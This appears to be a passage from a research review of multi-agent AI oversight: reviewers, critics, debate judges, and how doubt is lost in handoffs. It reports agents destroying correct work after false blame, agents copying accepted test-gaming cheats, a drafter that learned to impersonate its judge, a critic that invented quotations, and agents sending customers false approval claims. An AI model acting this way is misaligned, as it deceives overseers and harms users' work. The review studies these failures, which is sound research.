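Yang and colleagues tried three changes to the pipeline, each on all 4,181 problems. The simplest required the executor to begin its reply by acknowledging the reviewer's notes. Uptake fell from 34% to 20% or slightly less, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could acknowledge the notes in a sentence without changing its answer, so someone reading a log of the replies would have seen it respond to criticism every time.

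Another version placed the reviewer's comments next to the current answer in the executor's working text, instead of in a separate advice field. Final accuracy rose to 86.3%. Just under a quarter of correct objections changed the next answer, more than in the version that required acknowledgment but fewer than in the original pipeline. Yang and colleagues call this a partial improvement in uptake, which is true only of the first comparison. The gain in accuracy must have had another source, perhaps better answers earlier in the process.

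The third change allowed more rounds of review within each attempt. It also brought final accuracy to 86.3%, but the share of mistaken objections that turned a right answer into a wrong one rose from 8% to 18%. The extra rounds gave the drafter more chances to accept both good and bad advice.

Acting on more of the correct objections does not always lead to more correct answers. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, on 835 problems, the pipeline acted on only 9% of correct objections, while open discussion acted on 74%. Yet the pipeline's final answers were correct on 65.6% of the problems, compared with 58.7% for open discussion and 60.5% for a single agent. A weaker model may gain more from ignoring other agents' mistakes than it loses by ignoring their good advice, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The pipeline's first submissions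 were hardly better than the single agent's (43.4% against 42.5%), so its review probably neither helped nor hurt much.

### Mistaken criticism that agents obey

In Tanveer's experiment, Flash-Lite ignored most of the mistaken criticism it received. Other agents give in to such criticism much more often when they can't check it themselves. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, built 365 tasks in which an agent has correct work and is then falsely told that this work caused a later problem. The agent's files contain reasons to believe that the work is sound, but the fact that would disprove the accusation is in an outside system that the agent can't reach. The best response is therefore to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

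In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's approved security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even though it recognized that it had no replacement and that removal would disable secure connections. Three other models kept the certificate and asked for the provider to check.

Mao and colleagues measured damage by replaying later events, such as attempts to connect to the site, on whatever the agent had left behind. The 14 models damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and acted on it. Stronger models often cited the evidence for the work before damaging it, as Claude Opus 5 did in 59% of its damaging runs. An approver or user who read only the agent's reasoning might therefore conclude that it had weighed the evidence properly.

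Agents were less likely to defend their work by citing evidence when they had built and verified it in the same session than when they had inherited it with saved records. The difference averaged 7 percentage points across the models.

The damage rates show that a mistaken rejection can ruin good work when the drafter can't check it. They don't measure how often an AI reviewer does this, because only some of the accusations came from other agents. The rest came from people, project files and misleading circumstances. So the low uptake in Yang and colleagues' pipeline isn't necessarily a failure, because a drafter is sometimes right to doubt its reviewer.

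Mao and colleagues also tested a rule that an agent must present new, checkable evidence before it reverses work that has already passed a check. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%. A program that blocked destructive actions when the conversation showed signs of a false confession reduced it to 11%. But every accusation in this benchmark was false, so an agent that rejected all criticism would have had a perfect score. Finding out whether the rule also stops agents from acting on correct criticism would require a test that mixes true and false accusations.

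### What an accepted cheat does to later work

A wrong approval can do harm beyond the approved work if other agents in a team copy what the approver accepts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems in which one test expects a wrong result. Correct code fails that test, so an agent can pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected result. The instructions forbid cheating and tell the agent to stop and report any task it can't complete as specified.

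Each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier code. In most of the experiments, the approver was a program that marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, which included a faulty one. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

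The 94% reflects two influences, because agents learned from the record both how to cheat and that the cheat had been accepted. Vaid separated these by changing the record while keeping the code the same. When the record included an "accepted" label and a sentence explaining how acceptance worked, 81 of 84 agents cheated. When only the label was removed, 74 did, and when only the explanation was removed, 68 did. Working code and one sign that it would pass were therefore enough for most agents to cheat.

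This comes close to testing the confidence claim, since the agents saw identical work with and without an approval. But Vaid measured copying, not belief. An agent may copy an accepted cheat because it has correctly learned that such code passes the check, even if it doesn't think the code is correct. The approval seems to have worked as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning to explain why they copied.

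An AI reviewer did much better than the automatic check. GPT-5.6 Luna read 172 cheats and approved only one. But Vaid emphasizes that 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw those cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, cheated themselves. The experiment had no comparison group with an empty record. In another of Vaid's experiments, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen anyone's work, when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The rejected cheats may therefore have done little to increase cheating. The reviewer's verdicts are still strong evidence against the idea that AI approvers generally let weak work through, though a cheat written into the code is easier to spot than a subtle mistake.

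Seeing a cheat accepted still influenced agents after the task ended. When agents went on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated, against 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Losing information at the handoff was useful here because it removed most of the bad example's influence.

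An approval also made later criticism less effective. When an honest teammate warned in the team chat that the test was faulty and that the rules forbade cheating, 20% of agents still copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. Some of this gap would exist without a warning, since agents copy accepted cheats more often anyway. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater.

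## Experiments that add a critic before the decision

A reviewer usually has to both find a draft's faults and decide whether to accept it. A designer can separate these jobs by adding a critic, an agent that argues about the draft and leaves the decision to a judge. The judge should approve fewer wrong drafts, because another agent has already looked for their faults. But the critic also adds fluent text for the judge to read, and fluent reasoning persuades many AI judges even when it is wrong.

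### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two agents argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for flaws. In consultancy, one agent argues for an answer and the judge hears no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the consultancy judge. An approver that reads a draft along with the drafter's reasons for it is also in that position.

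Early results favored debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave debaters a text that the judge could not see. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help, and human judges did better than AI judges in all three conditions. Some of the gain from debate may have come from debaters quoting the hidden text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added mathematics, coding and logic tasks, and debate beat consultancy on every task. But according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, when nothing was hidden from the judges, they did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

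Consultancy was also easier to beat than it sounds, because the experimenters assigned the consultant's side at random, so the consultant argued for a wrong answer about half the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that the AI judge in one early study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Some later experiments use "open" consultancy, in which the drafter defends the answer it actually gave.

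### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a setup close to an ordinary review step. A strong model drafts an answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then states whether it agrees with the draft and why. A weaker model from the same family judges whether the draft is right. The tasks were 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one.

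Each judge worked under four conditions. It saw the answer alone, the answer with the drafter's defense (open consultancy), the answer with the critic's opening statement, or a full debate in which the drafter and critic also replied to each other. The table gives wrong approvals, then wrong rejections, per 100 verdicts.

| Drafter and critic / judge | Task | Answer alone | With drafter's defense | With critic's opening | Full debate |
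|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 3.2 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 11.4 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

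In the first three pairs, full debate led to 7.3 to 10.0 fewer wrong approvals per 100 verdicts than consultancy. Most drafts were right, so this figure understates the effect on wrong drafts. Their false approval rate fell from roughly 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pair, from 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Opus. Wrong rejections did not increase, so an approval became better evidence that a draft was right. Gemini 3 Flash's approval multiplied the odds of a right draft by about 2 after consultancy and by about 4.5 after debate.

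How much the critic helped Opus 4.5 depends on the comparison. Opus 4.5 approved slightly fewer wrong drafts when it saw only the answer than when it also heard a critic. On the puzzles, the drafter's defense had made both judges more willing to accept drafts, right or wrong. The critic undid most of that harm for Opus 4.5, which also rejected fewer right answers with the critic than when it saw only the answer.

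Debate had no measurable effect on accuracy in the other two pairs. The samples were large enough to make a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points unlikely.

Extra computation does not explain the successes. In all three successful pairs, the version with only the critic's opening led to fewer errors than consultancy and used fewer tokens (31,000 versus 38,000 per problem for the larger Qwen pair). On the programming problems, adding a second consultant with its own answer did not close the gap.

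### When a judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that adding a critic helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right drafts from wrong ones and the judge checks the criticism instead of summarizing it.

The critic met the first condition in the three successful pairs. In the gpt-oss pair, it was slightly worse than the judge working alone, and in the smaller Qwen pair, it was less than a point better. All five strong models were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone was not enough for a pair to succeed.

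A test with a stronger judge also supports the first condition. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points of macro-F1, a score that gives right and wrong drafts equal weight. The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one without a critic and about the same with one. A critic therefore partly makes up for a weak judge, and a designer who can afford a better judge may gain little from adding a critic.

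A simpler prompt for the original judge also halved the lead, to 7.3 points. The longer prompt had included instructions to distrust the drafter's defense and to find a specific input on which the program failed, which may have encouraged the judge to invent bugs. In one case, the drafter and the critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of an error that the preceding line of code prevents.

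To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read the judges' explanations of their correct verdicts and note whether each judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code. With a critic present, the judges in the successful pairs did their own checking in 91% to 100% of cases. Gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, and Qwen3-4B's rate also fell. These two judges seem to have relied on the critic instead.

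The judges did not always follow the critic, though. In one programming problem, a gpt-oss critic correctly warned that the draft program fails when the input is 0, printing 4 instead of 1. Gpt-oss-20B answered with a table showing the program printing 1 because of a special rule for 0, which the program does not have. The judge approved the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

The second condition has weaker support than the first. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pair, so the results can't show whether the judge's checking matters on its own. The successful judges may also have checked less than their explanations suggest. With a full debate, their overall error rates were within 3 percentage points of their critics'. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, Elasky and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it identified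 correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but they conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view.

If so, the critic effectively decides what gets approved, and the judge's agreement adds little. The critic is still useful because it catches many wrong drafts that the judge would have passed.

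The update adds three pairs on mathematics problems, for a total of eight. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight, raising plain accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. One of the new successes is gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. But gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 when given only the answer, so debate only offset the harm from the drafter's defense.

Eight pairs, several of which reuse the same models, are too few to establish a general rule. The drafter, critic and judge in each pair also came from the same model family, and a critic from another family might notice different errors. One commenter on the update objected that letting the critic agree makes the setup "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The objection is fair, but the critic's freedom to agree makes the experiment more relevant to approval systems, where reviewers normally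 have that freedom.

### Frame inheritance

In nearly all wrong approvals on the puzzles, the judge accepted the drafter's account of what the task required and tested the answer against that account instead of the task. Elasky and colleagues call this frame inheritance. A judge that does this may check every detail and still approve a wrong answer.

In one puzzle, Opus 4.6 described the output as four copies of the input, two of them flipped. Opus 4.5, the judge, compared the answer with this description row by row, found that they matched and approved the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. One of the puzzle's examples has an input of the same size, and the bottom right quarter of its output is not a copy of the input. Opus 4.5 never checked the description against that example.

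When a critic took part, it objected that the answer contained the input twice, but later dropped the point. The judge in this case did more than repeat the critic's opinion. It went back to all five examples, saw that the input appears only once in each output, and rejected the draft.

Frame inheritance occurred in 89% to 100% of false approvals on the puzzles, regardless of which models took part or what the judge could read. It was less common on code, at 9% to 51% for the larger Qwen pair. The other two judges mostly took shortcuts on code, such as restating the drafter's claims as if they had verified them. Claude Opus assigned all these labels and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

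Critics made the same mistake. They showed frame inheritance in 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where they agreed with a wrong draft. This is understandable because the critic sees the proposed answer before forming its own view, as the FBI's examiner did in the Mayfield case. In the hypothetical report on wound dressings, an approver would inherit the drafter's frame by confirming that all four sources give the same figure without asking whether the sources are independent.

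Elasky and colleagues suggest having the judge compare the drafter's frame with the critic's and name the check that would best distinguish them. They did not test this.

### Rebuttals and critics trained to win

In the three successful pairs, letting the drafter and critic reply to each other added nothing measurable. The judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Only Qwen3-4B changed its verdict often. The replies turned 104 of its rejections into approvals and 28 of its approvals into rejections, without making it more accurate overall.

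Rebuttals may matter more when a system uses the judge's verdicts to select or train drafts, because the system then favors whatever the judge rates highly. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Arcadia Alignment (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and calculated which ones a weaker judge would select. On programming problems, stronger selection by the judge alone produced solutions that the judge rated higher but that were correct less often. Adding a critic reversed this fall in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal from the drafter further improved the selected answers on programming and on an easier set of grid puzzles, but made them worse on formal mathematical proofs.

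Arcadia Alignment also gave drafters working without a critic as many extra tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but on proofs the drafter used the tokens more effectively by thinking longer. This is one of the few tests that compare drafting with a critic to drafting alone with a similar number of tokens, though 28 questions are too few for firm conclusions.

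In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a drafter on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker judge accepted its solution. Without a critic, the drafter learned to manipulate the judge. By 60% through training, almost all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones even as it gave higher rewards.

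When the same model also trained as a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The drafter's best accuracy was only about 2 points higher (74.7%, against 72.6% without critic training), but it no longer fell as training continued. This matters most on tasks without an answer key, where nobody can tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the drafter's solution and the judge often believed them. Letting the drafter reply helped this weaker judge stay accurate, although the drafter also resorted to capital letters and accusations. Replies didn't help the normal judge,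 so a rebuttal may be useful mainly when the judge can't see through a critic's false claims.

All of this assumes that the critic opposes the drafter. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Tasks without a reliable answer key

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. In one comparison, GPT-5-nano approved 90% of wrong programs after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the programs. They thought that a judge that sees two confident debaters assumes at least one must be right.

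By May, Elasky and colleagues attributed the 90% to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions instead. In one task, the instructions implied that a series from January 1 to January 10 has ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. A review of all 1,140 tasks in the original collection found possible problems in 57%. An apparent false approval may therefore be a correct approval of work that failed a faulty test.

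There is usually no test for checking a research summary or a business plan. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues tried a critic on such work, though both name open-ended research as a reason to study debate. The closest experiments use questions that have known answers but require the judge to weigh evidence and arguments.

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. The share of these judges who were right rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, whereas consultancy made no significant difference. AI judges were tested without any planted belief, and their results varied much more. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.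 Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, so reading a debate can make a weak judge less accurate.

Rhetoric also sways people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Both debaters worked from the same facts, but in most debates one used a manipulative style, such as jargon, padding or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that debater, who argued for the true culprit in half of the manipulated debates and for an innocent suspect in the other half. The study used only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect.

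In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B judged disputed claims about Covid and the climate. A lone consultant improved their accuracy when it argued for the truth but sharply reduced it when it argued for a falsehood. Debate improved accuracy less than a truthful consultant did, but it better protected the judges, especially the weaker judge, against a wrong consultant.

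## Experiments on how doubt disappears when work is handed on

A judge or critic can weigh only the doubts that reach it. Many never do, because the next agent usually needs something definite, such as a search query, a form value or a short summary. March and Simon described the human version as "uncertainty absorption." In a simulated AI workplace, researchers can log every handoff and see which document first omitted a doubt and whether a later one restored it.

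### From a near-tie to a single query

Shi and colleagues use a simple example to explain how "confidence laundering" begins. An agent has to choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the first query both times, so the search tool receives the same text in both cases.

The next agent can't recover the lost doubt by studying the query more closely, because the query is the same whether the original choice was close or clear. It may notice that the search results are poor, but that is new evidence and doesn't show how close the original choice was.

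Summaries can hide doubt in the same way. In another of Shi and colleagues' illustrations, an agent must find out where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. It reports in its summary that Hans Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The film had a second composer, James Newton Howard, so the question was ambiguous, but nobody who reads the summary can tell.

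### How much doubt a handoff can carry

Shi and colleagues also tested whether extra information in the handoff helps. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered questions that require combining several facts, using a web search. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning. They then calculated the entropy of the groups,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of the 20 answers in group *i*. Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they scatter. Questions above a threshold counted as uncertain. A second program then had to predict which questions these were from what the model handed over.

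| What the handoff contains | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and some of the model's internal states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the predictor ranks the questions. It is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen uncertain question as more uncertain than a randomly chosen certain one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With a score, the predictor ranked two pairs in three correctly, only slightly more than with the answer alone. With a description in words, it ranked nearly four in five correctly.

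The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. About 79% of the questions that Shi and colleagues analyzed were highly uncertain, whether they were labeled easy, medium or hard in the dataset. If the test questions had the same mix, a predictor that always answered "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the one that used the description.

Internal states, the numbers a model computes while producing its answer, carried the most information. But people can't read them, and a second model can use them only if it has access to the first model's internals and can interpret them. A written description is therefore more practical for most systems.

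The experiment used one small model, and the predictor only had to detect uncertainty, whereas a real agent would have to decide what to do about it. The measure also misses confident mistakes, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain.

### A discount that nobody approved

EAIR, the source of the sales-office example, is a set of five simulated workplaces from Ma and colleagues at Microsoft, LMU Munich and the University of Notre Dame. Each workplace has defined roles, written policies, permissions and a known set of facts. The software logs every message and record, so the researchers can trace an error to the handoff where it arose and check separately whether a later step caught it.

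In the discount experiment, ten models each ran the same workflow 15 times. The finance manager favors an 18% discount, but only the pricing committee can approve it, and nobody has asked the committee. One agent summarizes the meeting transcript. Other agents, working only from earlier agents' documents, update the customer database and the sales forecast and draft an email. An agent playing the sales representative then sends the email, edits it or holds it back.

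The table gives the share of documents that misstated each detail the first time through the workflow.

| Detail | Summary | Database | Forecast | Email draft | Email sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How tentative the manager's support was | 94% | 55% | 54% | 37% | 36% |
| Whether anyone had made a decision | 2% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 25% |
| Whether anyone had submitted the request | 6% | 10% | 10% | 17% | 22% |
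| Scope of the discount | 0% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The summaries kept nearly all the facts of the offer, but 137 of 146 dropped the manager's hedge. The lower figures in later documents may reflect agents writing that approval was still pending, which is another way of expressing doubt. The summaries almost never made up a decision. A made-up decision most often appeared first in the customer database, as it did in 41 runs. The database's status field has four values, and none fits a case where one manager likes the idea and the committee hasn't heard of it. The notes field rejects anything over 200 characters, so the agent has to choose what to leave out.

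When sources disagreed, agents also usually chose the firmer claim. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine the database and the summary when they contradicted each other. It chose the firmer version 41 times and the more cautious one 9 times, and it never reported the contradiction.

Later steps caught many of the handoff errors. There were 60 catches in the 96 runs with a handoff error, and 35 of them came when the sales representative decided what to do with the email. The representative never saw the database, so this is good evidence that a later check can help even when it has less information.

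In 38 of the 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the discount was approved or under review. (Two of these errors apparently arose only in the final email, since 96 minus 60 is 36.) Only 100 runs ended with an email, so 38% of the emails that customers received were wrong. The representative probably stopped some errors by holding back the email, which left the customer without an answer.

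Ma and colleagues also changed one part of the workflow at a time, with 30 runs of each version:

| Version | Emails sent | Wrong emails |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 9 (43%) |
| Less time pressure | 13 | 5 (38%) |
| Four more fields in the database | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| Rule to prefer the more cautious version | 21 | 5 (24%) |
| Compulsory query to the committee | 20 | 7 (35%) |

Agents given the extra fields sent more emails, and more wrong ones, than agents in any other version, even though the fields should have made it easier to record that the committee had not approved anything. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents took the filled-in fields as a sign that someone had completed a review. The committee's representative replied to the compulsory query in 29 of 30 runs, but a reply doesn't correct documents that agents have already written. The rule to prefer caution looks best because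 it reduced errors without reducing the number of emails. With so few runs, though, all these differences could be due to chance.

A doubt can also survive the handoffs and still have no effect. In the sales-office run, the requirement that the discount be approved was still in two of the intermediate documents, and the agent that sent the false email had noticed earlier that the approval was missing.

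All ten models sent a wrong email in at least one run, ranging from 1 of 15 runs for Grok 4.3 to 9 of 15 for DeepSeek V3.2. Every run used the same meeting, and an AI judge scored the documents, so the percentages may not hold for other workplaces.

### What survives a long chain

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a much longer chain without assigned roles or a database. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a short news article about library renovations and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the message it received, and so on for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times.

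Of the 26 details tracked, an average of 8.8 survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longest, while hedges, quotations and attributions tended to disappear. When the last agent had to rewrite the message for a human reader, it recovered almost nothing. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) also found losses at the handoff in all six models it tested, though it studied lessons that agents had worked out for themselves.

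When Ghafouri and Ferrara started with texts that expressed different degrees of certainty, the relayed messages converged on moderate confidence. Relaying can therefore tone down an overconfident claim as well as strengthen a tentative one.

People who read text from the end of a chain rated it as more credible and polished than the original, but recalled the facts less well. This supports part of the confidence claim, because readers trusted the text more when it contained less evidence, even though no one had approved it. Telling agents to pass on only what is important also encourages them to drop caveats, so a different instruction might preserve more of them.

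### Remarks that become records

An agent can also hand work on by storing a note that another agent reads days later. Memory tools such as mem0 and LangMem create these notes by using a language model to extract short "facts" from conversations. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested how much the wording of such a note matters.

An agent had to decide whether an employee, Alice, could use various resources. Its note listed her as an administrator, but she was only a viewer, with far fewer rights. The table shows the share of 72 decisions in which each model wrongly granted access.

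| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Attributed to "a user" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Falsely attributed to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
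| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 81% depends on the mix of requests, so comparing rows is more useful. Except for Haiku, the models gave a claim from an unnamed user about as much weight as one from an official record. Their decisions varied with how confident the sentence sounded, although "reportedly" made almost no difference. Sonnet's responses mentioned the uncertainty in 18 of 19 sampled approvals based on that word, but it still granted access. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned the uncertainty. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tested, had a much lower rate of wrong approvals, at 5% across three kinds of hearsay.

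When Alice really was an administrator but a note stated flatly that she was a viewer, all three models tested refused her legitimate requests, so these results don't just reflect a tendency to say yes.

Hedges worked less well in a second task, in which agents approved expenses against a budget that the note overstated. All five models approved too much in 38% of decisions after an unhedged statement, whatever its source. Adding "probably" reduced the rate to 5% for Haiku but only to 33% for Sonnet, and it had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. Stating that nobody had ever reconciled the figure lowered the rate to between 0% and 5%.

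Kwon then tested what happens when a stored fact goes out of date. In these conversations, Alice became an administrator and later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned that she had lost it, both memory tools updated their notes, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, the tools kept the old fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

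This is weaker evidence of lost doubt than Kwon suggests. Examples such as "Alice made admin last Friday" are casual but not tentative, although Kwon describes the original remarks as hedged. The tools had no hedge to remove, and they had no way to detect a change that nobody mentioned. A smaller test of another memory tool, Zep, is more convincing. When the input was a rumor that someone had been promoted, Zep stored the promotion as a plain fact in 11 of 12 cases. It never did so when the input said "probably".

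When the agents could also check a staff directory that gave Alice's true role, all three models tested decided every request correctly, despite the wrong note. All five models given only a note marked as untrustworthy, and told to pass on any decision that depended on it, passed on every request, even when the note was right. The instruction therefore prevented wrong approvals only because the models made no decisions.

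This test shows why a second approver who reads the same note is a poor substitute for a second source. The directory was always right, though, so the test can't show how agents choose between two unreliable sources.

### Where to write the doubt down

Many systems can't give every decision a second source, so it matters whether a summary can preserve doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms. One put the doubt in brackets after the claim, as in "(unconfirmed)", and the other put it in a separate field labeled for certainty. A model then summarized each claim and seven other notes in 25 words or fewer, and another copy of the model judged whether the doubt was still there.

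Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30% of cases when it had its own labeled field and in 14% when it was in brackets. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 56% and 41%. Padding the bracketed version didn't help. At the 25-word limit, Haiku turned 28% of the bracketed claims into plain facts, compared with 11% of the labeled ones.

The word limits were deliberately tight. In an earlier run with looser limits, the strongest model kept every doubt in both forms, so an agent with room for a full paragraph may not need a special format.

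Asking an agent to restore a missing hedge was less effective. In a small pilot, Kwon had a model repair 8 of 10 notes this way, and none of the final verdicts changed. The model tended to put the restored doubt in brackets, and the next round of compression removed it.

A warning label can be passed on and still have no effect. In *Manufactured Confidence*, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen wrongly granted 77% of requests whether or not the note about Alice's role was marked unverified. Yet in Jiao and colleagues' experiment, attaching the model's own verdict that the evidence was weak nearly eliminated laundering. This may be because their label described the evidence for the specific claim, while a general "unverified" tag could apply to almost anything in a database. EAIR's extra fields suggest another risk, which is that a field about approval may be mistaken for approval.

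### When a report of an error counts as an error

Some studies of handoffs may exaggerate how far errors spread. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions gave the wrong destination, while the other two agents had the right one. When every agent could read the others' work, the share of facts that an AI judge marked as contradicted rose from 28.9% to 55.4%. An earlier version of the paper interpreted a similar rise as errors spreading from agent to agent.

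But the judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, including ones like "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". An agent that writes this has caught the error and is warning the next agent. The scoring therefore penalizes agents for reporting errors, as they should in a good handoff, and does so most in systems where agents see more of each other's work.

Rodrigues had three AI judges from different companies relabel the outputs, separating each agent's own claims from claims it attributed to others. Sharing the agents' work raised the error score by 20.0 percentage points when both kinds of claim were counted, but lowered it by 2.1 points, which could be due to chance, when only the agents' own claims were counted. Of 50 outputs by the booking agent's two teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the right destination.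 Rodrigues withdrew the original conclusion.

The correction doesn't show that errors never spread. In runs with Llama, 2 of 40 teammate outputs adopted the wrong destination. The agents were also instructed to point out discrepancies, an instruction many real systems lack. People have not yet checked the new labels.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, avoid the problem by counting an error as adopted only if an agent commits to it or relies on it, and by excluding mentions that reject it. Scoring only the final answer doesn't solve the problem, because the same result can come from very different patterns of adoption and correction, as Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures*.

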